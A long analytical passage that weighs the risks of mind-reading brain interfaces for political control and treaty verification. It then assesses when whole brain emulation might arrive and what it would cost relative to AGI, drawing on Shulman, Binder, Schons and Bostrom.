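Shulman objects mainly to the 70% estimate for development. He thinks effective mind-reading and control may well be harder than AGI, because engineers have to connect their devices to complicated living tissue on which they can't experiment freely. He guesses that AGI will arrive before any government could run the regime Rafferty describes.

*Cause Area*, a 2022 post that argues for developing beneficial neurotechnology before harmful kinds, gives some support to this view. It estimates that devices then in clinical trials could have large-scale effects in one to five decades, with a mean of thirty years. Most of those devices were treatments for disease, and they would have to do much more to be usable for political control.

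Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that interfaces capable of political control come into mass use before AGI. If this replaces Rafferty's 70%, the cautious estimate becomes

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.12%

and the less cautious one becomes about 0.63%. A government might still use interfaces after AGI arrived, but AI could by then give it other ways to watch and control people, so much of that danger would belong in an estimate of AI risk.

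Even 0.12% may be too high, because the calculation leaves the other factors unchanged. Rafferty's 5% estimate for spread allows most of a century, but if interfaces came into mass use five years before AGI, one government would have to establish control and every major power would have to follow within those five years.

#### Dominance without conquest

Shulman thinks the spread factor is too low for a different reason. A dictatorship wouldn't have to defeat its nuclear-armed rivals if it could outgrow them. By taking the lead in AI or in settling space, it could eventually control most of the resources that humanity will ever use, while the free countries survived as a small minority.

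Doubling the spread factor to 10% would double the recalculated figure to 0.24%. But a state that outgrew the rest of the world through AI would owe its dominance to AI, and might need interfaces only to keep its officials loyal. Shulman's first correction removes most of the cases in which interfaces matter before AGI, while the second mainly concerns what happens afterwards, so the two don't simply cancel out.

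#### Free countries could use the technology too

Rafferty assumes that free countries will keep falling at something like the present rate. Shulman replies that they could also use interfaces to make their institutions more stable. Soldiers and police could swear to uphold human rights and the constitution, and devices open to public inspection could confirm that they meant it. A president planning a coup would then have trouble finding anyone to carry it out. Shulman adds that AI security forces could also be motivated to uphold human rights and the constitution.

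In the earlier illustration, the effect would depend on how far free countries' yearly chance of falling dropped. If it dropped from 1% to 0.1%, 90% of them would still be free after a century, but only 37% after a thousand years. If it dropped to zero, every country would keep the kind of government it had when the technology spread.

A permanent constitution has dangers of its own. If a government in 1800 had been able to bind its army to the laws of the day, it might have made slavery very hard to abolish. The founders would have to leave people free to change the rules peacefully. They would also have to decide who could alter the oath, and a would-be dictator would try to control that process first.

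### What machines can read

Shulman also doubts that interfaces will be able to read complicated thoughts. The early stages of vision are similar in everyone, and researchers can work out what the neurons represent by showing people pictures. But each brain develops its own way of representing an idea such as loyalty to a party, so a decoder trained on one person may fail on another person.

Early results from brain scanners supported his view. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang et al., 2023) describes decoders that were each trained on one person's fMRI recordings from about sixteen hours of listening to stories. A decoder could recover the gist of new stories that person heard, but it performed poorly on other people. People could also make it much less accurate by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

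Decoders now need less training on each new person. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2025) adapted existing decoders to new people with about an hour of scanning, and the people being scanned could watch silent films instead of listening to stories. Software can learn to translate between brains even though they may represent ideas differently. The person must still lie motionless in a large scanner and pay attention, so the method isn't suitable for monitoring a population.

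Brain implants can pick up words that a person doesn't say aloud. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex. The system decoded sentences that participants imagined saying with up to 74% accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It also detected some numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to use inner speech.

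The researchers tested ways to prevent such leaks. In one, the decoder ignored inner speech until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. This protects patients from accidentally broadcasting private remarks, but a government that controlled the software could remove the protection.

The study makes one part of Rafferty's argument more plausible. A regime might be able to catch people silently rehearsing a forbidden sentence, at least if those people had implants and had helped to train the decoder. The study doesn't come close to showing that a regime could detect an official who no longer believes in the party but isn't putting the thought into words. An official could also rehearse a forbidden slogan because he was worried about saying it by mistake.

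### Proving that a promise is sincere

Shulman sees a potentially enormous benefit in reliable mind-reading. Governments often reject arms agreements because a rival could cheat in secret. If rival leaders could prove that they had no hidden weapons programme or secret AGI project, governments could more safely give up their own. Members of a joint AGI project could likewise prove that they weren't trying to subvert its goals. Another commenter imagines leaders declaring twice a day, under a lie detector, that they have never intended to break a treaty, an idea he thinks came from Bostrom.

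*Cause Area* applies the idea to businesses. Companies that control the hardware needed for AGI could restrict its sale to customers who pass an accurate test of their commitment not to build certain dangerous systems.

#### How accurate the test would have to be

Suppose inspectors give a lie-detection test to 1,000 officials, one of whom is hiding a weapons programme. If the test catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people, it will probably catch the liar, but it will also flag about 100 innocent officials, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags will be guilty. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the inspectors can expect the test to flag only about one innocent official.

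Daily use would require an even more accurate test. If an honest leader made the declaration twice a day, or 730 times a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with independent errors would give them about a 52% chance of failing at least once in a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 73,000 declarations. In practice, some honest people might fail repeatedly because their brains responded unusually, and repeating the test wouldn't help them.

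A less accurate test could still be useful if failing it led to an inspection rather than to war. Inspectors could visit the laboratory, examine its computers and clear an official who had failed the test but was innocent. A cheating government would have to fear even a 50% chance of failing the test if inspectors usually found evidence of the cheating.

Missed lies would then be the greater worry, because governments could train their officials to beat the test. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis and colleagues (2011) used fMRI to detect when people concealed knowledge of a familiar date. They identified every case when participants did not try to beat the test, but accuracy fell to 33% when participants made tiny finger or toe movements as other dates appeared. Governments trying to beat a treaty test would have far more time and money to find such tricks.

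#### What honesty leaves open

Even a perfect lie detector can establish only what a person believes. A president can sincerely deny a secret programme if the generals never mentioned it, so inspectors would also have to test the people who run laboratories, budgets and data centres. A leader could also make a sincere promise and change his mind months later, after his country had begun to dismantle its defences. Regular tests could detect the change, but perhaps not in time.

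Leaders would have good reason to refuse the device. An interface that could check one statement about AI might also pick up military codes or write to the user's brain. The two governments would have to build and inspect the equipment together, and limit its output to something like a yes or no for each agreed statement. They would also have to rule out tampering with the officials' brains before the test, since a government able to alter memories could send officials who sincerely believed a false story.

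These requirements are easier to meet than those for controlling a population, because the leaders would cooperate and the questions could be simple and known in advance, so treaty verification might become feasible first. Shulman's doubt about timing applies here too, since a test that arrived after AGI would be too late to prevent a race to build it.

### Laws on neural data

Most of the recent laws on brain data apply to companies. Colorado and California amended their consumer privacy laws in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive information. Colorado generally requires businesses to obtain consent before using such data, and California lets consumers limit how businesses use it. Connecticut has since added neural data to its privacy law.

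These rules could stop a headset maker from selling a customer's recordings to an advertiser, but they are poorly suited to Rafferty's case. California's law covers businesses rather than state agencies, and it lets a business comply with a court order or subpoena, so the police could still seek the recordings that way.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. That case was against a company, but a constitutional right can also give citizens a claim against their government if the courts are independent enough to enforce it.

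UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, but it is not legally binding.

An older treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, offers stronger formal protection because it bars governments from suspending the right to freedom of thought, even in an emergency. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, and governments that have ratified it can still break it. Such rules are most likely to help in countries that are still free, where courts could stop officials from building a surveillance system before anyone used it to stay in power.

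The design of the devices may matter as much as the law. A commenter on Rafferty's post suggests encouraging consumer devices that stay outside the skull and mainly read the brain, so that fewer people want implants. With fewer implants in use, a later government would find it harder to punish thoughts directly, but millions of people would be wearing sensors. Devices that decoded signals locally and kept no recordings would leave that government less data to seize, though it could order manufacturers to change the software.

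## When human emulations could exist and what they would cost

Emulations could do little to prevent or cause a catastrophe if AI determined humanity's future before the first of them ran. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, makes the fullest argument that they will come too late. Its author posts as djbinder and appears to be Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher whose staff page at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) describes the same career. Binder wrote the memo with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also drafted most of the appendices containing the detailed cost estimates. He takes much of his data from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

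Binder thinks that human emulation is decades away unless AGI comes first and helps build it, and that even with that help it would take about a year or more. The first emulations would then cost far more per hour of thinking than people or AI.

### What researchers have built so far

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that accompanies the survey, Schons reports that nobody has recorded every neuron in the brain of any adult animal. Researchers have made much more progress on mapping the brain's wiring. The table combines his account with those of Binder and of Zanichelli and colleagues.

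| Species | Neurons | Wiring | Recordings of single neurons | Behaviour of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete since 1986, with nine more worms since then | About half the neurons, for a few minutes, in worms held still | Basic crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged and traced by software, with human checking unfinished | Nearly the whole brain, but too slowly to catch every spike | Basic whole-brain models, which researchers test mainly on predicting activity |
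| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for two adults | Part of the brain | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Samples of about a cubic millimetre | About a million neurons in the cortex | None from a whole-brain model |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex | Usually up to about a thousand neurons per implant | None from measured wiring |

Critics of emulation often point out that scientists have had the worm's connectome for forty years and still can't emulate a worm. The difficulty is finding the right numbers to put into the model. A connectome gives only limited information about how strongly one neuron affects another, and a crawling worm swings its head too fast for microscopes to follow all its neurons. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.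 The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic crawling, but Binder notes that it cannot learn and doesn't copy any particular worm.

Zebrafish larvae are easier to record because they are transparent. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. Schons reports that the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. The connectome will let modellers compare one animal's wiring with its own activity, which they can rarely do today. Schons thinks that with about $100 million for work of this kind, researchers could produce an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years.

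#### The "uploaded" fly

In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in living flies. The company Eon describes the result far more boldly in *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, calling it the first digital animal and writing, "A fruit fly lived a real life. We brought its brain back — digitally."

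According to Schons, the researchers silenced most of the model brain so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response. The model couldn't fly, court a mate or learn. It uses a real fly's connections to produce its responses, so it has a better claim to be an emulation than an animation would. But an upload of an individual should also keep what that individual had learned. Researchers could test this by training a fly to avoid a smell, scanning its brain and checking whether the model avoided the same smell. The 2024 study didn't include such a test. A virtual body that walked and groomed itself wouldn't be enough to show that a fly had been uploaded either, because the software controlling the body could produce much of the movement.

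#### Models of the human brain

The Digital Twin Brain, the 86-billion-neuron model from Fudan University, resembles a human brain much less closely than the Berkeley model resembles a fly's. Its builders guessed the individual connections and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. Even with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI), the model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, or 1/120 of natural speed.

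### Scanning a human brain

Binder divides the remaining work into scanning a brain and finding the rules by which its neurons operate. He measures scanning in scope-years (one microscope working for one year).

For electron microscopes, Binder starts from the claim that 20 machines took about four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, but that scan does not appear to have happened. Schons gives nearly the same figures, 20 microscopes for about five years, as a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of what such a scan would take. Eon says the 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain it has scanned at synapse resolution make up 47% of the neural tissue that anyone has scanned. If so, the world total is below four cubic millimetres.

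The mistake makes little difference to the conclusion. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's, so Binder's figures imply about 190,000 scope-years and the Wellcome Trust's imply 240,000. Binder puts the cost at around $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. The best current method took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Some light microscopes already collect images 56 times faster, but nobody has yet combined that speed with the slower method's finer detail, which an emulation would need. Doing so would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion. Technicians might also have to stain and image the tissue several times to identify enough proteins, which would raise the cost.

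Current work is on a tiny scale by comparison. Eon reports a rate of one cubic millimetre per month. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 42 years and a human brain about 100,000 years. But the work is easy to divide among machines, so a government willing to buy thousands of microscopes could scan a brain in a year.

Someone must then trace the wiring in the images. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing, which Binder scales up to 300 billion hours for a whole brain. This may be too low, because many neurons extend beyond a cubic-millimetre sample. Schons says a complete mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He also reports that PATHFINDER, a Google program, cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. Starting from 3.5 hours per neuron, that would still leave nearly four billion hours, or a year's work for almost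 two million people. A human connectome is therefore feasible only if software does virtually all the checking, which many experts expect soon.

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, far more than Binder's $4 billion, and that each one after that would cost tens of billions. He gets there by multiplying the expected cost of a mouse connectome by a thousand, assuming that software solves the proofreading problem. He uses present equipment costs, while Binder's figure depends on a combination of instruments that doesn't yet exist.

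Money also can't remove the risk of collecting the wrong data. Scanning destroys the tissue, so if researchers scanned a volunteer's brain and later discovered that they needed data on another protein, they couldn't scan it again. Binder therefore expects them to practise on at least one complete mouse brain first, and probably on several.

### Finding the rules of learning

A perfect scan would show a brain at one moment, but a brain keeps changing. Neuroscientists understand the fastest changes best. For decades they have tested equations that describe how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. They know much less about how connections strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and even less about how neurons grow and lose connections over days and weeks.

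Most existing models leave out the slower changes. In a simple model, the input to neuron i at time t is

input_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij s_j(t)

where s_j(t) is the activity of neuron j and w_ij is the strength of the connection from j to i. When someone hears a new name, the activities change at once. In a living brain, the strengths then change as well:

w_ij(t+1) = w_ij(t) + Δw_ij(t)

The update rules determine Δw_ij from the two neurons' activity and the chemistry around them. A model with fixed connections sets every Δw_ij to zero, so it can retain the name only while the activity continues. After that, it will respond to the name as if it had never heard it. Binder expects such a model to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is far too short for research or government.

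#### Why the rules are hard to measure

To learn the rules, scientists need to measure how a neuron of known type and state, with known inputs, changes over a known time. Electron and expansion microscopy can't record these changes because they destroy the tissue they image. Brain scanners leave the tissue alive but average over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average.

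Scientists could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then chemically preserve and examine them at chosen times. Binder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but he doesn't know how many are necessary. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, and neurons in a dish may not behave as they would in a brain.

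Simulating the molecules inside a synapse on a computer would avoid the wait, but currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement. AI might narrow that gap by inventing better algorithms. Binder thinks people differ mostly in their wiring, so much of the work of finding the rules might not have to be repeated for each person.

Small errors in the rules could be serious. Binder points out that antidepressants change emotional responses and that a one-unit change in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. He infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably be coherent but would drift from the original person, as someone might after years of taking a drug. This is one reason to doubt whether copies would stay trustworthy.

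The analogy may exaggerate the problem, because drugs act on enormous numbers of neurons at once, while random errors in a model might partly cancel out, though a systematic error, such as a wrong rule for one common type of neuron, would not. Zanichelli and colleagues say their survey offers only a glimpse of how connections change. Forecasts that rely on the survey are therefore much more informative about scanning and hardware than about the part of the problem Binder considers most uncertain.

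### When emulation and AGI might arrive

Forecasts of emulation use different methods. Schons based his on interviews with more than 50 researchers and on cost trends. Sandberg used a simulation that makes thousands of random draws for uncertain quantities, such as progress in hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and records when the last requirement for emulation is met. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists.

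The AI forecasts use different definitions of success. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus is about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, do well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game. Another is about the "first general AI system", which must also pass a two-hour test that allows images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on a wide range of exams and programming problems.

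*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events).

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition or uncertainty |
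|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | First human emulation, probably of a generic brain | Late 2040s | Optimistic; assumes success with a small animal first, and could be 20 to 50 years too early |
| Sandberg | Technology for human emulation becomes available | 2064 | Median, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation | 2125 | Median |
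| Binder | AGI | Probably 2031–2036 | Personal estimate; expects it within 20 years at most |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | As of July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | As of July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Medians, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which it considers 80% likely |

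*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every four to four and a half months. That would be a six- to eightfold increase each year, so AI could change greatly during a single stage of an emulation project. The estimate doesn't give a date for AGI, because a system could complete very long programming tasks and still be poor at other work.

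#### Disagreement among neuroscientists

The neuroscientists in the survey gave a median date of 2045 for emulating a worm and 2065 for a mouse. Schons hopes for an accurate fly or fish model within three to eight years and a convincing mouse in the 2030s. The gap may come partly from different definitions of success, but many neuroscientists also doubt the method. Respondents gave a median probability of about 40% that anyone could, even in theory, produce an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

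Schons's late-2040s date is for a generic model, which he expects to combine data from many brains. He considers preserving one person's memories and personality a further, more speculative step. The safety argument for emulation depends mainly on copying a known person, so even that date is too early for the technology its supporters want.

#### Whether emulation could still come first

Binder's claim that the forecasts for emulation and AGI have essentially no overlap is a little too strong. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, after Schons's date for emulation, and the expert forecast would be later still if it included the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century.

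But emulation would come first only if AI were as slow as these experts expect and emulation as fast as Schons hopes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 and a 10% chance that someone emulates a particular person by 2050. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. It is probably lower, because the software that traces neurons depends on AI, so slow progress in AI would tend to delay emulation too.

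The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. AI could transform research or politics before it surpasses excellent professionals in every occupation, so emulation may have less time than a late date on this definition suggests.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and Binder puts its annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. He accepts that spending on the scale of AI investment would bring emulation forward, but he doubts that anyone will spend so much before AGI, or that such a small field could absorb even a billion dollars quickly, since laboratories have to hire and train people first. If AGI were less than five years away, he would expect the money to have almost no useful effect.

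### What an emulation would cost to run

Binder calculates the cost of running a human emulation from the more detailed of two models in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. This model divides each neuron into five compartments and updates 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times per simulated second, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Most of those updates are unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. Binder therefore assumes that the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. He expects this to make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. The number of chips then depends mainly on memory, since the computer must store every synapse, including inactive ones.

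His central estimate is 20,000 chips of the power of Nvidia's H100. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an emulation would cost

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

An hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $40,000 if it ran at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $350 million.

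The calculation assumes that the emulation never sleeps. If it needed eight hours of simulated sleep a day to retain what it had learned, each waking hour would cost 50% more.

Schons also estimates about 20,000 GPUs, but this doesn't confirm Binder's estimate. Schons's figure is for the simplest possible model of each neuron, and he warns that the chips would spend most of their time moving data. Binder's figure is for detailed model neurons that can learn, and it assumes several efficiency gains that no one has demonstrated at this scale.

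#### Memory

Binder estimates that an emulation without long-term learning would need 16 bytes of memory per synapse, or about 2.7 petabytes. Learning roughly doubles this, because the computer must also record each synapse's recent history. Storing many of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need about 44,000 H100s.

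Binder reaches 20,000 chips only by deleting many of the weakest connections. Researchers haven't shown that a detailed brain model still works after this deletion, and some weak connections might hold faint memories or become important later. If the numbers that control learning also have to stay precise, the total rises to 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 chips. The emulation would then cost more than $110,000 an hour, above the $80,000 at the top of Binder's range.

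#### Speed

All the chips have to finish one step of the simulation before any can begin the next. Each step represents a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds to complete a step, and Binder calculates that they need about 11 microseconds just to update the neurons. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds for the whole step.

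By Binder's own figures, even five times human speed may be too fast. If each synapse receives one signal a second and each update moves 64 bytes, an emulation at human speed must move about 11 petabytes a second. At most, 20,000 chips could move 60 petabytes a second, but Binder expects them to achieve only 10–30% of that, or 6–18 petabytes, because the data are scattered through memory. Deleting weak connections would reduce the traffic, but even then the emulation could probably run at only about one to three times human speed, and an hour of its thinking would cost at least $13,000.

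These limits undermine Salamon's plan to turn a four-year lead into four thousand subjective years for emulated staff. At a thousand times human speed, each simulation step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, less time than a single round trip across the network takes. At five times human speed, the staff would have 20 subjective years. That would still be useful, but the leading project would need many copies to do much more than an ordinary research institute.

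There wouldn't be enough chips to run many copies. Binder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the world's stock would run 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and 50 a year later. Even the entire 2027 stock would run only 5,000, so the billions of workers that Shulman and Hanson discuss would require far cheaper computing.

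#### Simpler neurons and cheaper chips

A simple model of each neuron could reduce the computation needed to update neurons by a factor of about 100. This would make fast emulation easier, but it would only slightly reduce the number of chips needed, because synapses take up most of the computer memory. The simple model also wouldn't help if the details it leaves out turned out to affect a person's memory or personality.

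Chips will also improve. If the price of fast memory halved every three years, the cost of an emulation would fall from $40,000 to $200 an hour in about 23 years, or by 2049, which is close to Schons's date for the first human emulation. Today's prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of an emulation that arrives by ordinary progress in the late 2040s, but a better guide to the cost of one that AGI builds in the early 2030s.

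#### Distillation

The largest possible saving would come from distillation, in which developers train a smaller neural network to reproduce the emulation's responses. Binder cites Joe Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that the brain's cognitive work takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. One H100 can approach this rate on the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. If a person's mind could be compressed that far and fit in the memory of a few chips, it might cost a few dollars an hour to run, much less than the biological person costs.

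Binder thinks developers could probably distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. He is much less confident that they could capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over years. The full emulation might have to live through those years to provide training examples. At human speed, each year would cost about $350 million in computing. The emulation would also have to spend that time in the situations its developers needed.

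Distillation might also remove much of an emulation's advantage over de novo AI. A network that only matches the original's responses is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, like the language model trained on a diary, so developers would have to check whether it still shared the person's values.

#### Competition with AI

Even a cheap, faithful emulation would have to compete with AI designed for the job. Binder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model, or 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips. He expects AI to keep this advantage because brains evolved to keep bodies alive under severe physical limits, and a faithful emulation would inherit the resulting inefficiencies.

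The $2 rental price may be too low in a world with AGI. If each of the 2,000 AI workers that could run on the same chips produced work worth $200 an hour, an owner who ran an emulation instead would give up $400,000 an hour. Only a buyer who specifically needed a human mind would pay that much, for example to get the judgement of a particular trusted person. Running ten emulations all year would cost about $35 billion in lost income, which a government might pay but few businesses would.

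### If AGI builds the emulations

AGI could remove many of the delays. It could trace neurons without human help, design better experiments and manage thousands of microscopes. Binder thinks it would still have to wait for living tissue and chemical reactions, and estimates the main stages as follows:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months |
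| Scanning a human brain and reconstructing its wiring | 2–4 months |

Most of the stages have to happen in sequence, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder calls about six months very optimistic and says more than a year is more realistic. His summary, however, puts emulation "several years" after AGI, which fits his breakdown only if some stages fail and have to be repeated.

Attempts at human emulation might well fail. A mouse can't report whether it has kept its memories, so a successful mouse emulation would provide limited evidence that a human emulation would keep its own. Cautious developers might want to test monkey emulations as well. They would also have to watch a human emulation long enough to detect a slow change in character. At three times human speed, ten subjective years would take more than three calendar years.

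The stages also assume a very capable AI. A system only as good as human scientists could run many experiments in parallel, but it might not find shortcuts to the update rules. By the time AI could find them, it might already be powerful enough to be dangerous. This complicates Shulman's suggestion that early AGI could help develop emulation. The AI would have to be safe enough to trust and good enough at neuroscience to build emulations, yet improve slowly enough that human minds were still useful a year or two later.

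Developing microscopes and collecting animal data now might shorten the wait slightly, but AGI might supersede much of this work, and Binder expects working out the update rules to remain the slowest stage. His estimate of what a donor could achieve depends on how much this early work would help, and that estimate affects whether a calculation of risk should include emulation separately.

#### A halt to other AI

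Researchers would have far more time to develop emulation if governments stopped AI from improving further. Binder considers this the most favourable case for emulation. Emulations would no longer have to outperform AI that keeps improving, and researchers could use them to study alignment during the halt.

The cost would probably also fall. A moratorium could leave many AI chips without profitable work, and their owners might rent them for little more than the price of electricity. If each chip used about a kilowatt, including cooling, running 20,000 of them for an hour would cost about $2,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a twentieth of Binder's central estimate. An hour of an emulation's thinking would still cost more than an hour of a human professional's time, but a safety programme could afford dozens of emulations.

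The halt would have to last until emulations could be built. If it began after AI had become capable of building them, and governments allowed that use, a year or two might be enough. If it began earlier, emulation would still require decades of neuroscience. If the halt had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 81% chance of lasting two years but only about a 12% chance of lasting 20.

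Governments would also have to write the rules with emulation in mind. The easiest moratorium to enforce might be a ban on large clusters of AI chips, which would stop emulations too. If governments made an exception, inspectors would have to check that a laboratory with 20,000 chips was emulating a person and not training an AI. If the laboratory's staff began altering the emulation to make it more intelligent, someone would have to decide when it became the kind of system the moratorium was meant to prevent.

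## Whether brain research speeds up other AI

Even if AGI arrives before emulation, as most forecasts suggest, emulation research could still change the risk by informing other AI work. Researchers who spend twenty years recording neurons and testing models will learn a lot about how brains work before they can copy anyone, and developers of other AI can use their published findings.

In 2014, Bostrom expected engineers to build a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, before they could reproduce a person's beliefs and character. He thought their research would probably lead to brain-like AI even before the crude emulation worked.

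### What a half-finished project produces

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the worry most fully. It uses "partial emulation" for any model that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even if the model cannot talk or think. A program that accurately predicted how a single neuron behaves over long periods would count, because an AI developer could use it as a building block.

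The author thinks it would be great to solve nearly all the problems of emulation, but quite bad to solve between 5% and 95% of them. Most projects that made progress would probably end up in that range, because some parts of the brain are much harder to record, understand and compute than others. A team might have an excellent model of the cortex and still know little about the deeper regions that produce fear or affection. An emulation without those regions might lack humane values, so the team would have failed, but an AI company could still use the cortex model.

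A hypothetical project might have a 2% chance of producing a trustworthy emulation in time, which would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, and a 40% chance of stalling after it has brought AGI forward enough to add one point. Weighted by probability, success lowers the risk by 0.2 points and stalling raises it by 0.4, so the project does harm on balance. If AGI's earlier arrival adds only a tenth of a point, stalling raises the risk by 0.04 and the project is worth doing. The argument depends heavily on how much the project would speed up AI.

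#### Ways to avoid the leak

Emulation researchers could leave out the brain's learning rules, which may be what AI developers would most like to have. The author expects an emulation without them, which could behave like a person only briefly, to be about as useful as the language models we already have.

They could also let machine learning fill the gaps, by adjusting unknown parts of the model until its overall behaviour looks right. Some fly researchers already do this. Cowley and colleagues (2024) fitted their model to behaviour, and Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to perform a task. But training selects for any mechanism that works, and it is easier to find one of those than the one humans have. A human model completed this way could seem normal at first and become stranger as its artificial learning rules changed it. Its builders would also have shown AI companies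 how to turn brain data into a more capable machine.

Secrecy is another possibility, but the author doubts that anyone could prevent leaks from such a large project for so many years. Staff change jobs, and rivals gain something just from knowing that a method works.

One commenter on the post proposes starting with mice, since a mouse emulation would never become superintelligent however long it ran. The author replies that someone else could take the mouse model, enlarge its cortex and train it. The author also points out that people who hope emulations will outthink AI must believe that human brains have abilities AI companies haven't reproduced. If brains do have such abilities, the companies could acquire them from a partial emulation. This is a good reply to that hope, but a weaker one to people who want emulations for their character, because a supervisor of ordinary ability could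 be valuable simply because others had reason to trust it.

### Why Bostrom ranked brain-like AI last

Eth explains that Bostrom considers brain-like AI less safe than either de novo AI or emulations because it combines the disadvantages of both. It would be messy like a brain, so developers would find it harder to give it chosen goals than they would with de novo AI. It also wouldn't inherit compassion or other values from a particular person, as an emulation would. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety first falls as designs become more brain-like and messier, then rises steeply as they come close enough to a real person to share human values.

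Bostrom concludes that it might be better to promote de novo AI than emulation, even if emulation is safer, because a push for emulation could lead to brain-like AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he finds promoting emulation more attractive for someone who worries less about brain-like AI and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. If the timing were that close, a modest push could change which came first.

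#### What the early workshops concluded

Most people who discussed the question around 2010 wanted emulation to come before other forms of AGI but doubted that it would. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reports that the vast majority of workshop participants informally polled at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Someone describing the workshops held after a Summit told the essayist Gwern that everyone there wished uploads could come before AGI, but saw no way to develop them without first getting unfriendly brain-like AI.

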